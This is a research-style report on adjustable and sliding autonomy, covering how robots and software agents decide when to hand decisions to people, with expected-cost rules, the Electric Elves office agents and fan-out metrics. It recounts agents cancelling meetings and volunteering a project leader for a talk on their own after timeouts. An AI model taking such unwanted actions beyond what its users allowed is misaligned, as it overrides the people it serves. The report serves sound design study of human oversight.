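# Adjustable and sliding autonomy: when robots should hand decisions to people

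## What adjustable autonomy is and who can shift control

Adjustable autonomy means designing robots and other automated systems so that the division of decisions between a person and the machine can change during a task. Engineers use it for robots that can do most of a job alone but handle some situations badly, including robots that work on other planets, underwater, in damaged nuclear plants, in hospitals and on city streets.

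A wheeled robot with an arm, sent to fetch a pump from a storeroom shelf, can work with different degrees of autonomy. Under full manual control, or teleoperation, a person watches the camera picture, drives the base with a joystick, steers the arm and closes the gripper. Under full autonomy, the person names the pump and the robot does everything else, including working out what to do if the box is stuck. In one intermediate setting, the robot proposes each action (drive to the shelf, reach, grasp) and waits for approval. In another, it works alone until it meets a choice it cannot make, such as between two boxes with nearly identical labels, and only then sends someone a picture and asks which to take. The four settings differ in who makes the decisions, though the arm might follow the same path in all of them.

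Decision authority is the right to make a given choice, which is separate from carrying out the motion. If a person chooses the left-hand box and the robot lifts it, the person has authority over that choice. A transfer of control moves that authority from robot to person or back. A help request is the robot's call for a person to decide, confirm or take over. The trigger is the measured quantity that starts the request, such as the robot's confidence that it has read a label correctly, and the threshold is the value at which the robot stops and asks. A decision point is a moment when a person has to decide or approve. The propose-and-wait setting has one before every action, while the ask-when-stuck setting might have none all day.

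If the robot asks for help only when its confidence drops below 50 percent, it will sometimes carry off the wrong pump, and nobody will stop it. This is neglect, in which a robot goes without help it needs because it does not ask or because the person has stopped paying attention. If the robot asks whenever its confidence is below 99 percent, it will query nearly every box, and someone looking after several such robots will get requests faster than they can answer them well, which is overload. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the same dilemma from the software's side. The machine should pass a decision to a person who would make it better, but each interruption has drawbacks, and the person may never reply.

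In adjustable autonomy, a designer can decide independently who may start a switch in control, what triggers it, and whether all or only some control is transferred. Discussions of the subject often don't distinguish these choices.

### Who may start a switch

In the simplest arrangement, only the person can shift control. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) describes such a system from NASA's Johnson Space Center, in which a user chose among three modes for a robot in a simulated space station. In autonomous mode the robot did the job itself, and in tele-operated mode the user moved its arm. If the user chose semi-autonomous mode, which the team thought perhaps the most useful, the software paused before every elementary action and prompted the user to choose who should carry it out.

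A system is human-gated if the person decides when to take over, and robot-gated if the robot decides when the person takes over. In a mixed-initiative system, either can start the switch. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) describes two versions of one robot team built at Carnegie Mellon University. The operator could step in only at the robots' request in the first version, but at any time in the second. The first version suits an operator who also looks after other teams, and the second suits one who has time to watch.

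A person or robot that is allowed to start automation may not be allowed to end it. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) borrow two policies for ending automation from the human-factors researcher Sarter. Under management by exception, the robot continues until somebody stops it, for example while wandering around a building to map it. This works if people can easily see when the automation has reached its limits. Under management by consent, the person agrees to a limited task and the robot ends it by itself, for example when it reaches a goal. This works better when the limits are hard to see or the operator is busy elsewhere.

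Real systems mix these categories. For more than six months, Scerri and colleagues ran Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunches for a research group at the University of Southern California. The assistants decided when to consult their users, but some users wanted a guarantee that certain decisions would always come to them. The researchers therefore added constraints that let users forbid or require particular actions. The software still initiated shifts in control, but within limits that users had set.

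### What sets off a switch

Scerri and colleagues group earlier systems by when they transfer a decision. Some systems compare the expected benefit of asking with that of acting alone. Others hand over the decision whenever uncertainty is high, a mistake could do serious harm, or the machine lacks the ability to decide.

Uncertainty and risk of harm are easy to confuse, but one can be high when the other is low. The storeroom robot may have no idea which of two identical bolts to pick, but either will do. It may be 95 percent sure that it is unplugging a spare pump rather than the one that cools the building, and asking a person is still well worth the interruption. A rule based on expected benefit takes both uncertainty and harm into account, but it requires an estimate of how bad errors and interruptions would be.

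Task type is a cruder trigger that requires no measurement. In *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control* (Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, 1999), a robot arm maintained a mock experiment bay. The arm was not dexterous enough to remove the bay's shielding blanket, so a person always did that. The arm also held each finished crystal up to a camera, and a human expert decided whether to put it back or replace it. The designers knew in advance where human judgement was needed and fixed the decision points there. Fixed decision points are predictable, but they cannot cover problems that nobody foresaw.

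The operator's state can also trigger a shift in control. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) reports a taxonomy by Feigh and colleagues with five families of trigger: the operator, the system, the environment, the task or mission, and time and place. A system might take on more of the work when the operator's workload passes a threshold. The right threshold seems to depend on both the person and the task. In research by Rusnock and colleagues that the survey describes, a higher threshold left people busier in every case but gave them a better grasp of the situation only in some tasks.

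Triggers can also shift control from the person to the robot. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a robot should switch to its onboard autonomy when the communication link slows, and return to manual control when the link recovers.

Any trigger that relies on the robot's assessment of itself will miss errors the robot does not detect. Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues give the example of an arm that has moved to the wrong place while its control system has no sign of the error. A trigger based on uncertainty will not fire in this case, so a person has to notice the error and nudge the arm into position. This is a good argument for letting people start a switch in control even when the robot can request one.

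### Taking turns or blending

In traded control, either the person or the robot has authority over a stretch of work at any one time. Handing control back to the robot is difficult because the world changed while the person was in charge, and the robot's model of it may now be wrong. For example, the person might have forgotten to secure a fastener, or put a tool down at a slightly different angle from the one the robot expects.

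Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues illustrate this with a light that the robot has to pick up with its left arm. The user takes over for the grasp, commands the right arm by mistake, and picks up a fire extinguisher. The robot's monitoring software keeps running during manual control, so it still waits for the left arm to close. The user notices the mistake, grasps the light properly and hands back control, but the right arm is still holding the extinguisher. The software detects this because the designers had added a camera check of every arm the user could have moved. Without this check, the robot would have resumed work with incorrect information about what its right hand was holding.

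In blended control, usually called shared control, a person and a machine control the same motion at the same time. Goodrich and colleagues used it in a mode they called intelligent teleoperation. The robot treated the operator's joystick input as a desired direction and weighed it against its estimate of the collision risk, so pushing the joystick towards a wall did not simply drive the robot into it. If the operator kept pushing for long enough, though, the robot obeyed, so control shifted through persistence, with no single moment of transfer.

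Contreras and colleagues make roughly this distinction, between systems that change the level of autonomy during a task and systems in which person and robot share the work. For them, sharing includes joint steering as well as a person giving high-level directions that the robot carries out. One robot can combine both approaches. The storeroom robot could drive itself to the shelf, then let a person steer the arm while software keeps the gripper away from the neighbouring boxes.

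### Levels of automation

The best-known scale of machine autonomy has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their arms. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts alone. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* (2023), a review that applies the scale to farm robots, explains two of the levels between. At level 4 the robot suggests a course of action, which the person is free to reject. At level 6 the robot chooses an action and carries it out after a limited time unless the person vetoes it. If the person has wandered off, a robot at level 6 will therefore still act, while one at level 4 will not.

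The main objection to a single scale is that it doesn't show which part of the job the machine is doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. One storeroom robot might find and identify every box by itself but need approval to touch anything. Another might recognise nothing, yet plan and perform the whole grasp once a person clicks on a box. Both would land somewhere in the middle of a ten-point scale, even though the first needs a person to judge its proposals and the second needs a person to recognise objects.

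Four functions don't cover everything people mean by "more autonomous". In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) point out that a system's level of autonomy can refer to how complex a command it accepts, how many of its subsystems run themselves, when it will override manual control, or how long it can operate alone. A rover told to look for layering in a rock needs more autonomy than one told to drive ten metres straight ahead, and a rover that must last a year needs more than one that must last a day. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in medical care, adds who sets goals, approves high-risk actions and remains accountable. Saying that a robot "raised its autonomy level" is nearly meaningless without specifying which of these changed.

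### Where the idea came from

Remote control works badly over a slow link. The operator moves the joystick, waits for the picture to catch up, and may have overshot by then. Work on undersea and space machines led to a solution called supervisory control, in which a person gives instructions and watches while a computer near the machine handles the fast corrections.

Dorais and colleagues put the round trip for a radio signal between Earth and Mars at up to 40 minutes, far too long for people on Earth to drive a rover on a lengthy mission. A crew on Mars could drive it, but their time would be too scarce to use on steering across miles of dull, safe ground. Full autonomy was also unattractive, because much of the development effort would go into situations that the rover would probably never meet. Dorais and colleagues thought it simpler to build a robot that could call on a person. Kortenkamp,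 Burridge and colleagues at Johnson Space Center recount how their work on traded control grew into the more general approach that they called adjustable autonomy.

Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University treated an operator's divided attention as a form of delay. When an operator turns from robot A to robot B, robot A must wait for input, so methods for coping with delays caused by distance should also help one person look after several robots. They drew neglect curves, which plot a robot's effectiveness against how long the operator has ignored it. A teleoperated robot's effectiveness starts high and drops almost at once. A fully autonomous robot's effectiveness stays level but starts lower, since it can do fewer of the things people want. Robots that follow waypoints fall in between. In 2001 these curves were sketches that had yet to be tested in experiments, but they became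 the starting point for later estimates of how many robots one person can run.

*Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Assembly by Coordinated Teams* (Brookshire, Singh and Simmons, 2004) describes construction work by the Carnegie Mellon group, in which three robots docked both ends of a suspended beam and an operator could step in at any time. Sellner and colleagues then divided control more finely, so that a person could take over monitoring a step while the robot kept executing it, or take over executing it while the robot kept monitoring. *Sliding Autonomy for Peer-To-Peer Human-Robot Teams* (Dias, Kannan and colleagues, 2008) lists capabilities that teams of several people and several robots need, including requesting help, staying coordinated during an intervention, and learning from past interactions.

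### Rival names

The vocabulary is a mess. The same word can refer to opposite designs, as these five works show.

| Work | What "adjustable" means | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Dorais and colleagues | A person, another system or the machine itself changes the level during operation | None needed |
| Scerri and colleagues | An agent varies its own autonomy by transferring decisions | None needed |
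| Sellner and colleagues | Suggests a level fixed before the task starts | "Sliding": the level moves back and forth during the task |
| Hussein and colleagues | Only the person changes the level | "Adaptive": only the software does |
| Contreras and colleagues | Only the person changes the level | "Sliding": only the machine does |

Scerri and colleagues presented Electric Elves as an example of adjustable autonomy, but it would be adaptive under Hussein and colleagues' definitions and sliding under those of Contreras and colleagues. Sellner and colleagues called one of their systems "mixed-initiative sliding autonomy", which is a contradiction in terms under the 2024 definitions. Their reason for avoiding "adjustable" is a little odd, because they say they share the concept of Dorais and colleagues, who had explicitly defined "adjustable" as a change made while the system runs.

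In the rest of this report, "adjustable autonomy" means any design in which decision authority can move between robot and person during a task, whoever starts the transfer. "Sliding autonomy" means adjustable autonomy with many intermediate settings, often chosen separately for each subtask. This is close to Carnegie Mellon's use of the term. "Mixed initiative" means that either the robot or the person may start a transfer.

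## Theory of when a robot should hand over a decision

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose the storeroom robot has to choose between two boxes, and can either pick one itself or ask a person. Let p be the probability that the robot picks wrongly, q the probability that the person does, C the cost of a wrong pick, and c the cost of asking, which includes the interruption and the time the robot stands idle. Acting alone has an expected cost of pC. Asking costs c for certain, and the person may still be wrong, so its expected cost is c + qC. Asking is cheaper when pC > c + qC, and dividing by C gives the basic rule:

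p > q + c/C

Take C = 100, c = 2 and q = 0.03. The threshold is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. A robot with an 8 percent chance of error should ask, because acting alone costs 8 on average and asking costs 5. Now put the same question to someone in a hurry, who gets 10 percent of such questions wrong. The threshold rises to 0.12 and the same robot should go ahead alone, even though nothing about the robot or the boxes has changed. (Asking a busy person also tends to cost more, which raises the threshold further.)

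Making an error more harmful has a limited effect on the threshold, because C appears only in the term c/C. With the hurried person and C = 10,000, the threshold is 0.1002. The threshold never falls below the person's error rate, q, however grave the harm. If the robot is wrong 5 percent of the time and the person 10 percent, handing over a decision where an error would be catastrophic doubles the chance of catastrophe. It would be better to lower q, by giving the person more time or a clearer picture, or to find a third option, such as leaving both pumps plugged in.

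People who want humans to make every grave decision can still object that a robot's mistake is worse than a person's, perhaps because nobody can be held to account for it. If it is twice as bad, the floor drops to half the person's error rate. This position is coherent, but it depends on the claim that a robot's mistakes are worse, and high stakes alone don't support that claim.

The rule also needs p and q for each case, because averages can mislead. A label smudged enough to confuse the robot may well confuse a person looking at the same camera picture. If a designer measures q on ordinary boxes, the threshold will be too low for the hard ones, and the robot will ask too often.

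Horvitz applied the same kind of reasoning, with benefits as well as drawbacks, to interruptions at a desktop computer. As Scerri and colleagues describe it, his 1999 prototype LookOut helped people manage their calendars and could act, do nothing, or open a dialog with the user. The choice depended mainly on the probability that the user had a particular goal. There are two thresholds because the software can err either by scheduling a meeting the user doesn't want or by failing to schedule one the user does want. With the first set of figures above, and with a missed meeting as bad as an unwanted one, the software should act if the probability that the user wants a meeting is above 95 percent, do nothing if it is below 5 percent, and ask in between.

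### Rules that use a single quantity

Each of the simpler triggers that Scerri and colleagues list (uncertainty, harm and lack of ability) can serve as a rule on its own. The table compares these rules with the expected-cost rule on three invented decisions, keeping q = 0.03 and c = 2. In this comparison, the robot asks under the uncertainty rule when p is above 0.10, under the harm rule when C is above 500, and under the capability rule only when it cannot do the job at all.

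| Decision | p | C | Cost of acting alone | Cost of asking | Cheaper choice | Simple rules that get it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged label on a cheap part | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.3 | Act | Uncertainty |
| Unplugging a clearly marked pump | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 32 | Act | Harm |
| Similar labels on two costly parts | 0.08 | 100 | 8 | 5 | Ask | All three |

The uncertainty rule leaves out how much an error matters and how good the person is. Lowering its cut-off to 0.05 would fix the decision about costly parts, but the robot would still interrupt people about cheap ones. The harm rule leaves out both error rates, so it hands the decision about the clearly marked pump to someone three times as likely as the robot to unplug the wrong one. The capability rule doesn't cover cases in which the robot can do the job but might do it badly, or account for whether the person would do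 better.

The harm rule is easier to defend than the table suggests, because designers often know C better than p. If the robot estimates its chance of unplugging the wrong pump at 0.01 and the true figure is 0.20, acting alone has an expected cost of 200, which the harm rule would have prevented. An expected-cost rule depends on a good estimate of p, and getting one from a real robot is itself a research problem.

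### What happens when nobody answers

The discussion so far has assumed that the person always replies. Scerri and colleagues found out what happens when the person doesn't while building Electric Elves. Each member of the research group had a software agent, called Friday, that could reach its user through a dialog box on a workstation, a Palm handheld computer or a mobile phone. The agent's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would make it to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than the agent. But if the agent asked and got no reply, the other attendees would be left waiting in the meeting room.

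In the first version, each agent learned two decision trees, which are branching sets of questions about a case, from a dozen recorded attributes of each situation and the user's answers about what to do. One tree predicted the action the user would want, and the other predicted whether the user would want the agent to take it without asking. Early tests were promising, but whenever the second tree predicted that the user would want to be asked, the agent waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues wasted their time turning up to meetings.

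The team then added a limit, so that after five minutes without a reply the agent acted by itself. Performance improved, but once the agents were running around the clock they made some dramatic mistakes:

- One cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
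- One postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- One volunteered Tambe, a leader of the project, for a presentation he didn't want to give.

A single hand-over fails here because the user may not respond. If the agent keeps waiting for an answer, the team has to wait too. If it takes the decision back after a fixed time, it may make a damaging mistake, since it handed the decision over because it wasn't competent to make it.

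### Transfer-of-control strategies

The remedy was to plan for the possibility that nobody would answer. A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of steps the agent follows until someone makes the decision. Some steps give the decision to a particular party, perhaps with a time limit. Scerri and colleagues write H for the human user and A for the agent. Other steps, written D, change arrangements with the rest of the team to allow more time for the decision. In this notation, the failed five-minute rule is H(5)A.

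In the sequence ADH, the agent first tries to make the decision itself (A). If it can't decide in time, perhaps because its computer is busy with more urgent work, it tells the rest of the team that the joint activity will start late (D). The delay inconveniences them but makes further waiting less harmful. If the agent still can't decide, it asks the user and waits (H). For the office agents, D meant postponing or cancelling a meeting.

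To compare strategies, the agent needs to know how good each party's decision would be, how likely each is to reply by a given time, how the cost of waiting grows, and what a delay costs and saves. For "ask until time T, then act", the expected value, counted minute by minute, is

Σ P(t) × [Q_H − W(t)], summed over every t up to T, plus P(no reply by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability that the reply comes in minute t, Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. The original formula is an integral over continuous time and also allows the quality of a decision to change.

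A robot should take a decision back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's answer over its own. With C = 100 and q = 0.03 as before, and a robot that errs 13 percent of the time, the person's answer is worth 10 units more than the robot's. Suppose replies take five minutes on average, and a reply is equally likely in each minute however long the robot has already waited. If waiting loses half a unit a minute, the expected loss from waiting is 2.5 units. It is still 2.5 units after ten minutes without a reply, so the robot should keep waiting until the person answers. If the loss jumps to 4 units a minute when colleagues sit down in the meeting room, the expected loss becomes 20 units, and the robot should take the decision back then. Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back if the chance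 of a reply stays constant and the loss per minute doesn't increase.

In an example where waiting costs grow exponentially, a delay is most valuable when the chance of a prompt reply is moderate, because extra time doesn't help if the person is about to answer anyway or won't answer at all. The best number of delays depends on the costs and reply rates, and any number can be optimal under some combination of them.

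The researchers generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers to see whether complicated sequences of transfers mattered outside one office. In 70 percent of cases, the best strategy had more than one transfer of control. When waiting did almost no harm, the agent usually did best to give the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, it did best to give that party a brief chance and then decide alone.

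How quickly they rise depends partly on the machine's design. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls a system strong if it always stays in a state from which it can still reach its goal with human help, even when people answer late or make mistakes. A Mars rover has a safe mode for this purpose, in which it stays in contact with Earth, waits for instructions and keeps its battery charged, because no instructions could help it if the battery ran down for good.

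### Choosing a strategy automatically

The best sequence changes when the user leaves the office, so the agents needed a way to choose as events unfolded. Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a series of choices under uncertainty. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The solution is a policy, which gives the best action for every state. An algorithm finds the policy by giving each state a rough value, then repeatedly updating that value from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values barely change.

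The model for a single meeting had 2,800 states. Each state specified who had control, whether that person had replied, the time relative to the meeting, and where the user was. The agent earned rewards if the meeting took place and the user attended. It received penalties for keeping colleagues waiting, for contacting the user (more by phone than by dialog box), and for each postponement, with an infinite penalty for the fourth. Under one resulting policy, the agent asked the user, waited, and in some circumstances then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes without further permission.

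The estimated values show why one fixed strategy would not suit every meeting. Users replied in about five minutes at their workstations and in about an hour by Palm handheld. For a small meeting with an active participant who was in the office, acting alone had a value of 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely had −277, and asking and then acting had 41.9. For a large meeting with a passive participant who was away from the department, asking before acting had the same value as acting alone, 14.6.

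### Seven months in an office

Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000. Their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes on their own. The agents also ran auctions to choose presenters for research meetings and settled five out of seven without human involvement. They never repeated the four kinds of mistake listed above. Their remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

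The auctions did not need such a complex model, because their costs hardly varied from one auction to the next. Scerri and colleagues replaced the decision process with three lines of code that gave the human leader a chance to decide and then let the agent decide. When run on the logs of past auctions, the code closed the bidding within a few hours of when the full model had.

This is decent evidence that a planned sequence works better than a fixed time limit, at least in one office. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because the system's designers were among its users and nobody ran the old version alongside the new one. Some people adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case their agents decided they were late and postponed the meeting. The project's lessons concerned privacy and social norms as well as autonomy (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008, *Electric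 Elves*). A sister system that monitored travel went less smoothly when the US defence research agency DARPA adopted it (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008, *Beyond the Elves*).

A more basic weakness is that the meeting model counted every user's reply as correct, which amounts to setting q to zero. The threshold in the expected-cost rule then becomes c/C, which approaches zero as the stakes rise. An agent built this way will defer to people on the gravest decisions even when those people are likely to be wrong. This hardly matters when the question is whether you will attend your own meeting, but it matters a good deal when the question is what a smudged label says.

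As the model's penalty for rearranging the team was increased, the number of states in which the computed policy was to ask the user first rose and then fell. When the penalty is low, the agent can postpone a meeting on its own, because little is lost if it is wrong. When the penalty is very high, the agent can rule out postponing, and it announces that the user isn't coming. In the middle range neither choice is clearly right, so the user's knowledge is worth the interruption.

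The number of states in which the agent asked also peaked in the middle when the researchers varied the value placed on colleagues' time, but for a different reason. When that value was high, the penalty for waiting for a reply was too large, so the agent acted alone even though its decision was likely to be poor. These counts describe a computed policy, not how many questions real users received, but they are a reason not to assume that higher stakes always mean more asking. Higher stakes always mean more asking under the simple rule only because it treats the penalty for asking as fixed and ignores the choice between different ways of acting alone.

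### Learning how much autonomy to use

Electric Elves depended on its designers to supply the costs and probabilities. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe robots that learn some of this from the people who help them. A competence-aware system has four levels of autonomy:

- With no autonomy, a person performs the action.
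- With verified autonomy, the robot must get approval before it acts.
- With supervised autonomy, the robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
- With unsupervised autonomy, no person is involved.

The robot plans with a Markov decision process in which it chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. It starts by assuming that all of the person's responses are equally likely, then uses their approvals, refusals and overrides to estimate how likely each response is for each action in each situation. It then looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, including the person's effort.

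The fuller account, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2023, sets penalties for a simulated car. The penalty to the person is 2 units for approving an action and 1 for supervising it. The penalty to the system is 3 for a refusal and 10 for an override. If r is the probability that the person objects, the expected total is about 2 + 3r when the car seeks approval first (verified autonomy) and about 1 + 10r when it acts under supervision (supervised autonomy), ignoring what the car does after a refusal. The car should therefore seek approval first when r is above one in seven. This threshold depends on the chance that the person will object, whereas the basic rule uses the chance that the robot is wrong.

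A robot that could give itself any level of autonomy would be dangerous, so the system uses what Basich and colleagues call gated exploration. Designers first set which levels the robot may use in each situation, with tighter limits where failure would do more harm. If the robot predicts that a neighbouring level outside those limits would work better, it must get a person's permission before trying it. Some levels make no sense in some situations. For example, a car that has pulled into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle can't safely stop and wait for approval, so its initial choices are supervised autonomy and handing control to a person.

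The paper includes a proof that the robot eventually settles on the lowest-cost level in every situation. With enough responses, the robot's estimates approach the person's true habits, so it can work out which level that is, and exploration gives it some chance of reaching it. The proof requires four conditions: the person nearly always responds the same way to the same situation, those habits don't change over time, the robot keeps encountering every situation, and the person is willing to allow each level on the way to the best one.

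In a simulated campus delivery task, the robot sought approval for 45.8 percent of its actions in the first run. By run 150, after about 275 responses, it sought no approval, did 87.5 percent of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. In the simulated passing task, the car used the best level of autonomy in almost 90 percent of states after fewer than 60 responses. The remaining states were ones it had visited rarely or never. Robots often need help most in rare situations, although the shortfall is small on an average day.

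### Can people supply the feedback that the proof requires?

The journal version tests consistency with simulated people who gave the right response 80, 90 or 100 percent of the time. The car reached the best level in every reachable state with all of them, though the 80 percent person had to give roughly twice as many responses, so random mistakes mainly slow learning. Results were similar with another simulated person who started at 60 percent and improved by 10 points after each route, but this was an easy test because that person was perfect after four of the hundred routes.

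Systematic disagreement is worse. A robot might be able to open push doors but not pull doors, and have a model that doesn't distinguish between them. If a person consistently approves every push door and refuses every pull door, the answers will look random to the robot. The robot still converges, but on a low level of autonomy for all doors.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, measured the effect of missing features in another simulated delivery task. The people in it judged crosswalks by visibility and doors by size and opening mechanism, but the robot's model included none of these. On a fixed route, the standard system found the best level of autonomy in fewer than 40 percent of the states it visited.

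The repair method starts by finding situations in which the robot can't confidently predict the person's response. The software then searches the robot's unused sensor data for a feature that correlates with the responses, and adds it if it improves predictions for data held back for testing. On random routes, this brought the system to the best level of autonomy in nearly all states. On the fixed route, the robot crossed only one crosswalk, so its data didn't vary enough for it to learn that visibility mattered. The method also can't find a feature the robot can't sense.

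There is little evidence from real people. Basich and colleagues analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype self-driving car, comparing three types of override with 11 features of the car's model. Only two of the 66 correlations were stronger than 0.4, and the strongest was −0.55. The drivers also differed from each other. For one type of override, the same feature had a correlation of −0.15 for one driver and +0.26 for the other. The researchers conclude that the model lacked features the drivers were using, and give the plausible example of a driver who takes over from a safely waiting car because traffic is building up behind it. But the weak correlations could also mean that the drivers were inconsistent, and the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

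The requirement that people's habits stay fixed looks even more doubtful. Zilberstein, who is also a co-author of the competence-aware work, points out that people learn, get tired, need time to switch tasks and make errors even at things they do well. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that people's feedback will change as they watch the robot perform, but argue that it should settle as long as the robot's abilities stay the same. That is reasonable for someone learning what a new robot can do, but it is a weak answer to fatigue, which recurs daily, or to a shift change that brings in a supervisor with different habits.

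Even perfectly consistent feedback can be wrong. The theory defines the best level of autonomy as the one with the lowest cost given how a particular person responds, so a person who underrates the robot will permanently keep it at too low a level. A person who overrates it is more dangerous. The journal version avoids this problem by assuming that people understand the robot well enough to stop any action it can't perform. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) instead starts with machines that assess their own knowledge and ability to carry out a task.

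Under supervised autonomy, the model does not distinguish between a person who gives no feedback because they are satisfied and one who has stopped watching. Inattention therefore makes the robot seem more competent and more likely to work unsupervised, where it gets no feedback. In the simulated passing task, the car ended up performing the whole manoeuvre unsupervised and learned nothing more from people. If its abilities or the road had then changed, nobody would have overridden it to correct its behaviour.

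## Theory of how many robots and requests one person can handle

The expected-cost rule defines the cost of asking, c, for one robot and one person. When a person looks after several robots, c also depends on what the other robots need at the same moment. A question may be worth asking when the person is free but not when six other robots are waiting.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

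Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without a person. Interaction time is how long a person needs to set it going again. Together they give the fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can keep working at once:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot works for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can keep ten such robots going, because ten one-minute interactions fit into each 10-minute cycle. Each robot takes a tenth of the person's time. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) calls this share robot attention demand.

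Fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, depends heavily on what counts as acceptable performance. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the expected time before a robot's performance drops below a threshold chosen by the designer. A higher threshold shortens the neglect time and lowers the fan-out. A designer can even raise fan-out by making the robot worse. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to run into trouble, so a person can ignore it for longer.

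Ten is an upper limit, reached only if the robots need help in perfect rotation and the person moves between them instantly. If the person needs 30 seconds to work out what each robot was doing, the interaction time becomes 1.5 minutes and the fan-out drops from 10 to 7.

Robots also have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this to the formula:

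fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Robots may wait because the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that they need help. With an average wait of 1.5 minutes on top of the switching time, the fan-out falls from 7 to 4.

The waiting term is a rough penalty. A robot in a queue uses none of the operator's time, so the operator could serve more robots if longer waits were acceptable. Waiting time also grows with the number of robots, so a figure measured with four robots won't hold for eight. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

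In their experiment, one operator supervised four simulated military aircraft. Including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67 percent, and unnoticed problems caused most of the delay. Even with highly automated aircraft that the operator managed by exception, the prediction fell by 36 percent. They also cite several studies in which people did significantly worse when busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the earlier example, that limit alone would reduce the number of robots one person can handle from ten to seven.

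### Measuring fan-out

The direct way to measure fan-out is to add robots until the team stops getting more done. This takes many trials, so Olsen and Goodrich suggested giving people more robots than they can use and counting how many are active on average.

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, used the shortcut with simulated robots searching a maze. They first tried to measure neglect time by placing a robot at random and timing it until it got stuck. The measured times were too long because real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and set it short goals when they didn't trust it. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula divides activity time by interaction time to get fan-out.

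Most of an interaction happens in the operator's head and can't be timed, so the formula was tested indirectly. Three kinds of robot had the same interface, so dividing activity time by fan-out should give about the same result for all three. Eight people raced to find 10 targets with 18 robots. They competed for cash prizes because earlier volunteers without prizes had often not bothered to use many robots. The table gives the average number of active robots.

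| Robot's response to an obstacle | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off and continues | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a way round | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

On the large screen, the computed interaction effort was about the same for all three robots, as the formula predicts. The small screen forced people to scroll and raised the effort by 25 to 46 percent. It rose most for the simplest robot, which people steered almost continuously, so the formula worked less well when fan-out was close to one. The planning robot's fan-out nearly doubled when the maze had fewer obstacles, so a fan-out figure means little without a description of where the robot works.

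### How well the formulas predict a team's performance

Crandall and colleagues tried to predict team performance from measurements of individual robots. They made operators neglect a robot for a set time by giving them arithmetic problems or a second robot to guide, and recorded how the neglected robot's performance fell. After 30 seconds, a robot following a list of waypoints still worked at about 40 percent of capacity, while one that needed instructions at each junction had fallen to nearly zero.

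They then measured two kinds of robot with 13 people, predicted how long teams of three robots would need to collect nine goals, and tested the predictions on 24 other people. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes, teams that relied on junction-by-junction instructions finished much faster than predicted. Their operators had posted robots in different regions and ignored any robot with no goal nearby, which worked because any robot could collect any goal. The formula treats robots as independent, so it could not account for this strategy. It still ranked the teams in almost the right order, which is often all a designer needs.

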